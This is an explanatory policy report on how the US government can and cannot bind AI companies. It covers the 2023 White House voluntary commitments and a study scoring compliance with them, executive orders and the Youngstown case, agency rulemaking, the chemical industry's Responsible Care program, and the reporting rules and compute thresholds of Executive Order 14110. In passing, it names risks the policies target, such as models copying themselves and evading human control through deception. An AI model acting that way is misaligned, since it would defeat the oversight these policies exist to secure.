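# Government–Industry AI Safety Summits and Binding Rules Without Legislation

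## How the US government can bind AI companies, and how it cannot

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence. Presidents have instead called the leading AI companies together and obtained signed safety promises. Joe Biden did so with seven companies in July 2023, and Donald Trump with six in September 2026. A convening is a meeting like these, at which the executive branch asks AI companies to agree to something. It usually produces a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law requires the company to make or keep. A binding rule is a duty that a court or an agency can enforce even if the company does not consent.

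A president who wants AI companies to behave in a certain way can use a signed promise, a contract or testing agreement, an executive order, an agency rule, or a statute, which only Congress can pass. To see how these differ, suppose that an imaginary company called Larkfield builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and that the White House wants outside experts to test each new one before the public can use it.

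### Promises and contracts

The simplest option is for the government to ask companies for voluntary commitments. If Larkfield promises in writing that independent experts will test its models before release, the promise covers only Larkfield, which still picks the experts, decides what they may examine and can drop the practice next year. When the Biden White House announced AI companies' commitments, Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, said the government would use "every lever" to enforce them and added that "we do need legislation." But there was no exact outline of how the White House would hold a company to its word, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). If Larkfield breaks its promise, it gets some bad press. The next president can stop asking for such commitments without having to repeal anything.

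A promise can gain some legal force after it is made. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can enforce public pledges, although the 2023 text's broad language and lack of deadlines would make a case harder. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* explains that in negligence cases, courts judging whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do. If most developers used outside testers and Larkfield did not, a person harmed by its model could cite that difference as evidence of negligence. Larkfield's signature would matter less in that lawsuit than its competitors' practices, and the lawsuit could come only after someone was harmed.

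A contract binds a company more firmly than a promise does. A federal department could buy an AI company's model on condition that outsiders test it, then cancel the deal or sue for damages if the testing never happened. A testing agreement, under which a company gives a government laboratory early access to a model, may be much less binding, depending on its terms. If either side can leave at any time, breaking the agreement has about the same consequences as breaking a promise. Both arrangements also need the company's consent, so they cannot bind a company that wants neither government business nor government testing. A new administration can let a testing agreement lapse, and agencies can usually end a federal contract for their own convenience.

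### Executive orders

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which must follow it because they work for the president. Private companies don't, so an order binds them only if some other source of law supports it. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, neither the Constitution nor any statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders. Everyone accepts that presidents may issue them, but an order has legal force only if it rests on a power that Congress has delegated or the Constitution grants.

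The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest, sued, and won. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected that method of settling labor disputes in 1947. Two statutes did let the government take property under certain conditions, but the administration admitted that it had not met them and complained that the procedure in one was "much too cumbersome."

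That left the Constitution as the only possible source of authority for the order. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker." Black observed that Truman's order looked like a statute, since it opened with reasons, set rules of conduct and gave an official power to write more of them. Only Congress could have enacted those provisions.

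Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject. A president is strongest when using a power that Congress has granted and weakest when acting against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," where the legality of an act may depend on events as much as on legal theory. Silence from Congress on AI safety therefore does little to help a president, who still needs some independent constitutional power to act. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone, as Richards notes.

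The powers Congress grants the president also have limits. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that lets presidents "regulate" imports. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that "regulate" does not cover tariffs. Six justices agreed on that reading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Only three of them also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political weight. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. An order that stretched an old statute to cover AI developers would therefore face trouble even before judges who dislike the doctrine.

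If the president ordered every AI developer to submit its models to outside testers, and cited no statute, Larkfield could ignore the order or challenge it in court, as the steel companies did. The president would get further by instructing agencies to write testing guidelines, buy only from developers that use outside testers, or use a power Congress has already delegated, such as those in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defense. The president's power to set conditions on government purchasing also has limits. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

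An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it with another order. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's, each within a month of taking office.

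### Agency rules and statutes

A federal agency can write regulations that private companies must obey, which a president alone cannot do, but only if Congress has delegated that power to it by statute. An agency that uses this power properly "stands in the place of Congress and makes law," according to a 1987 court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. If no statute grants the power, a court can throw the rule out.

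Agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and names the statute it relies on. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reviews the comments, changes the proposal if it sees fit, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and its replies to the comments. The rule normally cannot take effect for another 30 days. A White House office also reviews significant rules, both before they are proposed and before they are final, and can press for changes.

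Agencies may skip notice and comment for guidance documents and for matters involving contracts, grants, or military or foreign affairs. They may also skip it when the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Courts read the exceptions for contracts and foreign affairs narrowly, according to ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a federal guide to the law. Guidance is the easiest of these to issue, but it does not bind a private company the way a rule does.

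An agency can impose a binding rule on Larkfield only if Congress has given it authority over the safety of AI models. With that authority, the agency can propose outside testing, hear Larkfield's objections and require the testing anyway, with whatever penalties the statute provides. Larkfield can sue, and a court may set the rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. These protections also slow down the next president, because repealing a rule takes the same procedure as making one and can also be challenged in court. Congress can overturn a rule more quickly with a fast-track resolution, but it needs the votes to pass one.

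Congress can also write a duty directly into a statute instead of leaving it to an agency. For example, a statute could bar developers from releasing a frontier model until an independent tester has examined it. The duty would apply to every company that fits the description, including those that never came to the White House. Congress chooses who enforces it (an agency, the attorney general, sometimes private citizens) and sets the fine. Only a later statute can repeal it. A hostile president may enforce it weakly, but it remains law, and the next president can enforce it. But the bill must first pass both chambers, including a Senate whose rules give a minority many ways to stop it, and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

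### Five questions

The instruments differ in whether they impose a legal duty, who checks compliance, whether the findings are public, what the penalty is, and whether the arrangement survives a change of president. The answers for Larkfield's outside testing are below.

| Instrument | Legal duty on Larkfield? | Who checks? | Findings public? | Penalty | Survives a new president? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
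| Signed promise | No | Larkfield, and any outsider who takes an interest | If Larkfield publishes them | Reputation; perhaps a lawsuit | If Larkfield keeps its word |
| Contract or testing agreement | As far as its terms go | The agency that signed | Depends on the terms | Lost business or damages; little if either side may leave | Until the agency ends it |
| Executive order with no statute behind it | No; it binds agencies | The White House, over its agencies | If agencies publish them | None for Larkfield | Until a successor revokes it |
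| Agency rule under a statute | Yes | The agency | Depends on the rule | Set by the statute | Yes, until a new rulemaking, a court or Congress removes it |
| Statute | Yes | Whoever Congress names | Depends on the text | Set by Congress | Yes, until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |

Whether a commitment is legally binding does not by itself determine how much testing it produces or who reads the findings. A statute with a trivial fine and no inspector could produce less testing than an agreement that Larkfield takes seriously, and a company can have a legal duty even if nobody outside the government ever reads the findings.

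### Why governments ask and companies sign

On paper, a voluntary promise is the weakest of these instruments, yet presidents of both parties have started with it. Supporters cite speed first. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the Biden commitments, argued in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance* (2023) that informal measures "can be created and refined much faster" than laws and regulations. A promise also needs no vote in Congress and no comment period.

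The other common reason for using informal tools is expertise. Huddleston (2023) notes that in a fast-changing field, the people who understand the technology often work for the companies, and informal tools let officials deal with them directly. Companies can also try several ways of meeting a goal before anyone writes one into law. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices that federal regulators later built on.

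Legal scholars disagree about whether agencies should pressure companies informally instead of writing rules. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends the practice where the technology is new and the facts are unclear, but concedes that it is much harder to justify in a settled industry. Brito (2014), in a reply, objects that agencies often choose informal methods to escape review and other checks on their power. Both arguments can apply to the same meeting, since an agency can face real uncertainty and also want to avoid review. Wu's defense weakens as officials learn more about an industry, because they have less uncertainty to justify not writing a rule.

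Companies get good publicity from signing voluntary commitments at the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes another benefit, which is that companies remain free to design their own methods and use the same ones across several countries. Signing also gives them influence over later rules. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR in 2023 that established firms like such arrangements because they expect the "rules of the road" to benefit them, while newcomers have no say. These benefits don't guarantee that a company will keep its promise. Careful testing takes time and money, and a firm that skips it can release its product sooner than a rival that tests carefully, so even a company that would prefer everyone to be careful feels pressure to test less.

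Companies also accept voluntary commitments in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* said in 2023 that the commitments might guide later regulation "or perhaps forestall" it, because Congress would feel less urgency if companies were complying. Experimental evidence from environmental policy supports this idea. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) presented voters, activists and government officials with voluntary programs by companies. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less eager for tough regulation, most of all when every company in the industry had joined.

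Later work found much less evidence that companies' voluntary efforts reduce support for regulation. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two randomized studies with more than 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People thought the problem was already on its way to being fixed, which was associated with less support, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to fight the rules, which was associated with more. When the researchers repeated the 2018 experiment, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than two points among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information.

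So a signed promise probably does little to quiet the general public, though neither team asked about AI. The later studies did not test the officials who write bills or the activists who push for them. The 2018 effect was also largest when a whole industry signed up, which is roughly what a White House convening tries to arrange.

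## The 2023 White House voluntary commitments

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden stopped by to tell them they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. The group discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate safety, and how to protect the systems from attackers. According to the White House's readout from that day (2023), the executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and promised to keep talking.

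On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight written commitments. Eight more companies joined on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and mentioned that an executive order was in preparation. Biden signed the order that October. Apple became the sixteenth signer on July 26, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

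### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) sets out the eight commitments in about three pages. Outsiders can easily check whether companies are keeping some of them, but a few are so loosely worded that a company could hardly break them.

1. Companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts attack new models to find dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming. The testers were to look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at hacking, at control of physical systems, at a model's ability to copy itself, and at bias. Outsiders can check whether a company reports tests on each of these. They can't easily judge whether the tests were any good, and the text has no standard for how much testing is enough.

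2. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Anyone can verify that a company belongs to a forum. What members tell each other there is mostly private, and a promise to work toward something is very hard to break.

3. Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its maker. The duties are fairly specific: restrict access to staff who need it, run a program to detect insider threats, and store the weights securely. But outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for it, since publishing the details could help the thief.

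4. Companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes, or to add AI systems to the bug bounty programs they already ran. This is easy to check, because a bounty attracts few reports if nobody knows about it. The weak point is that each company decides which flaws qualify.

5. Companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, either with a watermark or with provenance data (a record of where a file came from), and to offer tools for detecting their own output. Anyone can generate an image and look for the mark. The promise leaves out text, as Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed in 2023, so it does little about written disinformation.

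6. Companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations and effects on society. Outsiders can check this one best, because the promise is to publish something. A company may still hold back results on dangerous capabilities if it thinks that releasing them would be irresponsible.

7. Companies promised to prioritize research on societal risks, which includes "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children." This is too vague to fail. One research paper or one partnership with a charity might count.

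8. Companies promised to support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. A large technology company with a health project and a free online course could claim to have done most of this before it signed.

Ee and O'Brien point out that the companies did not commit to any process for using red-team findings when deciding whether to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, disclose it, release the model anyway, and arguably still keep all eight commitments. The companies also left open when a developer should let the public download a model's weights, a question on which Meta differed from most of the other companies.

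### Which models, and for how long

A clause near the top limits the model-specific commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier," and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore covered nothing that the companies were selling on the day they signed, a limit that the law firm Proskauer's *Busy Week in AI* (2023) noted at once. A signer could also have built a new model about as capable as GPT-4 and released it without outside testing.

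The word "current" in the commitments is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and more models will pass it as the technology improves. If the threshold moves with the industry, a company has no obligations for a new model that is less powerful than a competitor's. The named examples suggest a fixed threshold, but no one was responsible for settling the question.

The commitments the September signers made have a different scope. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the promises apply only to models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company has produced. That makes sense for a company that might never overtake GPT-4, but it also lets a company release a cheaper, slightly weaker model outside the commitments. Other phrases also soften the September text. Testers need to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's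 capabilities and use case," and information sharing must be consistent with the company's contracts, so a confidentiality agreement could be a reason to withhold information.

These limits apply to the commitments on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarks and public reports, which all refer to models or systems "within scope" or "in scope." The commitments on information sharing, societal research and great challenges have no such limit. The limits therefore mainly narrow the commitments that are specific enough for a company to violate.

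The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ..." The commitments have no end date and are not tied to a particular president, and Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 left them unchanged. However, an intention is weaker than an undertaking, and the clause does not specify who decides when a regulation covers "substantially the same issues." It is also unclear whether a state or European law would count, so a company that wanted to drop its commitments could argue that such a law had already replaced them.

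The White House's July 2023 introduction to the voluntary commitments called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws and enforcement. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law, so the commitments, meant as a stopgap, became open-ended.

### Scoring the signers

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) assessed compliance at the one-year mark, drawing on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices. Stein-Perlman thought most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although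 the commitments specifically list that danger. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked compliance much more fully in their 2025 paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on words from the White House text. The three indicators for red-teaming, for example, were whether a company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. The researchers looked at what each of the 16 signers had published about itself up to December 31, 2024, and they judged the company's flagship model when an indicator concerned a particular model. Two of the four separately scored all 480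 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%.

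| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 companies scored zero |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
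| Marking audio and images | 4 | 92% | Several companies passed because they made neither |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |

Weight security was the weakest area. The average score was 17% if Palantir is given zero, as in the study's text, or 23% if it is given full marks, as in the score tables. Among the other companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. Most signers had published nothing to show that they protected their weights.

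The high score for marking audio and images is inflated by Anthropic, which got full marks because it made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove that the company did nothing. Adobe red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but got no credit because it had not made clear which risks the testers examined. Apart from the public reports, the signers never promised to publish proof of what they did, and a company may have good security reasons for saying little about its model weights. The researchers accept this but note that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so others could probably disclose more.

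The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report problems, although Transformer had reported a few months earlier that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Every indicator counts equally, so publishing reports is worth seven points and securing model weights only three. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, the average score would fall to 49%.

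Some companies described their compliance more favorably than Wang and colleagues did. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues did not, because they required something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty program but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. In a reply published by the Brennan Center (2025), Amazon wrote that it had tested its Nova models extensively in-house and had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon credit for internal red-teaming but none for external red-teaming, for which they found "no relevant evidence," although their notes on another indicator mention that Amazon reported using external red teams. Such scores are best read as a rough measure of what companies disclose,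 and small gaps between companies mean little.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would prove success. They also want promises tailored to what each company does, because strict rules on model weights make little sense for a signer that trains few models. Finally, they want signers to report publicly on their progress, perhaps six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments and what it had done to meet each one.

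### What changed, and what would have happened anyway

The companies did several of the things they had promised. By the end of 2024, eight of the 16 signers had published evidence of outside red-teaming, and seven had published evidence of internal red-teaming. Amazon said it watermarked every image and video from Nova and offered a way to detect the watermark. Six of the eight companies with audio or image models sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops standards for labeling where media came from. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the forum's six members ranked as the top six in the study.

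It is much harder to show that the commitments caused any of this. Some of it was under way before there was anything to sign. CFO Dive reported that, at the time of the May meeting, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had already agreed to let the public test their systems at DEF CON, a hacker convention held that summer. Proskauer, summarizing the July announcement, said the commitments reflected current safety practices. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers scored higher because the promises already suited how they operated. Their two-month head start explains little, since both they and the later signers had at least 15 months to publish evidence.

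The pattern of scores also gives some reason for doubt. Every company described its model's abilities, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers. Few showed that they had an insider-threat program, which costs money and attracts no customers. Commercial interest explains the bug bounty scores less well, because half of the signers scored zero even though companies have their own reasons to learn about flaws.

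The Frontier Model Forum is probably the strongest evidence that the commitments had some effect, because the companies had promised a forum five days earlier, though they may have planned it while negotiating the text. The commitments also gave officials a common list to work from. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice president, said in 2024 that they had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers in the United States and abroad.

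The 2025 scores can't establish whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because they have no baseline from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that didn't sign. At most, they show that the leading developers were doing many of the promised things 17 months later. There is much better evidence on an older voluntary program in the chemical industry.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

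In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust chemical companies in general, including those with good records. The share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, responded in October 1989 by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

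King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how little the program could enforce. The codes told companies what activities to carry out but set no results to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so cutting paper use in the office might have satisfied it. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report that was signed by its chief executive but that no outsider had to check. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

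Economists had predicted that bad performers might join a program like this to hide among good ones, and that members might adopt the codes without following them. Membership could also offer some protection to a company that had an accident, since it could cite the codes as evidence that it had not been negligent. Other scholars expected members to improve anyway, because executives would shame the laggards, absorb new values and learn from each other.

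King and Lenox could test these predictions because federal law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They gathered reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, covering 1987 to 1996. For each facility, they added up the releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected from a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry. A facility that emitted more than expected got a worse score. They averaged these scores across each company's facilities to measure how clean the company was for its kind, and used the yearly change in that average to tell whether it was improving.

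Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known companies. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. In models that compared the two groups and controlled for size, visibility and existing pollution, members improved more slowly. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison is a weak test because it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

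The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and it improved faster after 1990. Non-members improved faster than members, possibly because Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it. However, the study's models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others, and members may have looked dirtier at first because they reported emissions more carefully. Emissions are also only one of the things the codes cover, along with others such as worker safety and emergency planning.

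Like the original Responsible Care, the White House commitments ask for activities, such as red-teaming, without setting a level of safety to reach, and they have no penalties or inspector. They are weaker in one respect, because the AI companies didn't have to send anyone a yearly report on all their promises. The comparison has limits, though, because the AI commitments involve 16 companies rather than 130 or more, and a small group can watch its members more easily. The AI companies that scored best also signed first, whereas the chemical program attracted heavier polluters. But the AI scores count published documents, and the chemical study measured pollution. Researchers have no public database of AI harms or near-misses that would let them repeat King and Lenox's test on AI companies.

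Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the program cited a new management system and a mandatory security program "with third-party verification." King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that self-regulation works better when impartial outsiders check compliance and when members face pressure from activists or possible government rules.

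King and Lenox cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry runs to improve safety at its plants, as an example of a program with that kind of pressure. Fewer companies take part in it, they face less competition, and a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can act if the institute fails to persuade a member. The institute had twice given the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In July 2023 no federal agency had comparable power over an AI model.

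## The 2023 executive order on AI and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after the first seven companies made their promises at the White House. The order ran to more than 100 pages, and most of it assigned work to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for instance, had to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the Department of Homeland Security had to study whether AI could help people develop biological weapons. Section 4.2, however, required private companies to report on their most powerful models, including companies that had never signed a promise.

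Biden could not create that duty without authority from Congress, just as Truman could not seize the steel mills without it. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies. Section 4.2 would require, without a new law, some of the information sharing that the companies had only promised in July to "work toward."

### What companies had to report

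The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covers "dual-use foundation models." These models are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and can do many kinds of work. They also perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

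Developers had to tell the government about any training they were running or planning, and how they protected it from attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how the weights were secured, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response to those results. Until NIST published its testing guidelines, the results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. That list is close to the one in the July promises but leaves out bias and chemical and radiological weapons.

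The order required developers to report to the government but did not clearly require them to test their models. Before the NIST guidelines came out, a developer had to provide the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted," so a developer that had run no tests on biological weapons had no such results to report. Section 4.2 also gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a release or set a minimum level of safety.

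Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. Biden also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. For the cloud rules, he cited the 1977 emergency statute that Trump later used for tariffs, along with a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

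### The compute threshold

Developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply in advance. The order therefore set a temporary test based on computing power. Until Commerce chose a better test, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

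Developers can estimate the total before they start. Text models read their training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

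Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). The total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 operations. This is 10% below the 10^26 threshold, so Larkfield would not have to report the model. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 and Larkfield would have to report it.

With a total this close to the threshold, the counting method matters. If one multiplication plus one addition counted as a single operation, Larkfield's total would fall to 4.5 × 10^25, and it could more than double its training before it had to report. Commerce's later proposal counted them as two. The formula is also only approximate. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. Developers also train models further after the main run, and that extra training could push a total of 9 × 10^25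 over the reporting threshold.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of such data would exceed it, taking about 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed. At 40% of the maximum, the same work would take about 29 days, so the threshold covered clusters that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

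Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing power as the trigger at all. Computing power is an input, and a developer with better methods could build a more dangerous model with less of it. But a company can calculate the figure before training starts, and an official can check it against the company's hardware. No measure of danger can be calculated and checked in this way. In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold of 10^26 operations was above "all or virtually all models in use."

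### The survey and the proposed rule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports and surveys industries important to defense, was given the job. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. This was the first time the federal government had required developers to answer questions about the safety of frontier models, and it did so only once. Under the existing regulations, nobody had to report anything until BIS issued a survey, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) explains.

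BIS wanted to receive reports automatically, so it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11 and took comments until October 11. The proposal kept the main threshold and changed some of the others.

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological model | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
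| Speed of cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Network inside cluster | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of cluster | One data center | No such condition |

If the rule had taken effect and Larkfield had planned a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations for August 2025, the company would have had to email BIS by April 15, because each notice covered plans for the following six months. Further notices would have been due on July 15, October 15 and January 15. After the first notice, BIS would have sent questions, and Larkfield would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any partial answer and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. A company that stopped training such large models would still have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had stopped.

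BIS had to ask about the subjects in the order but could also ask about others. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, considered this the main advance over voluntary sharing, in which companies decide what to tell the government and when. A company that refused to answer could face civil or criminal penalties. But the public would have learned little, because the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense.

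The burden on companies would have been small. BIS estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all of them together, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies reported.

### The argument over the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information needed to administer the act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," and specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Congress has expanded the act's definition of national defense to include homeland security, energy, space and critical infrastructure.

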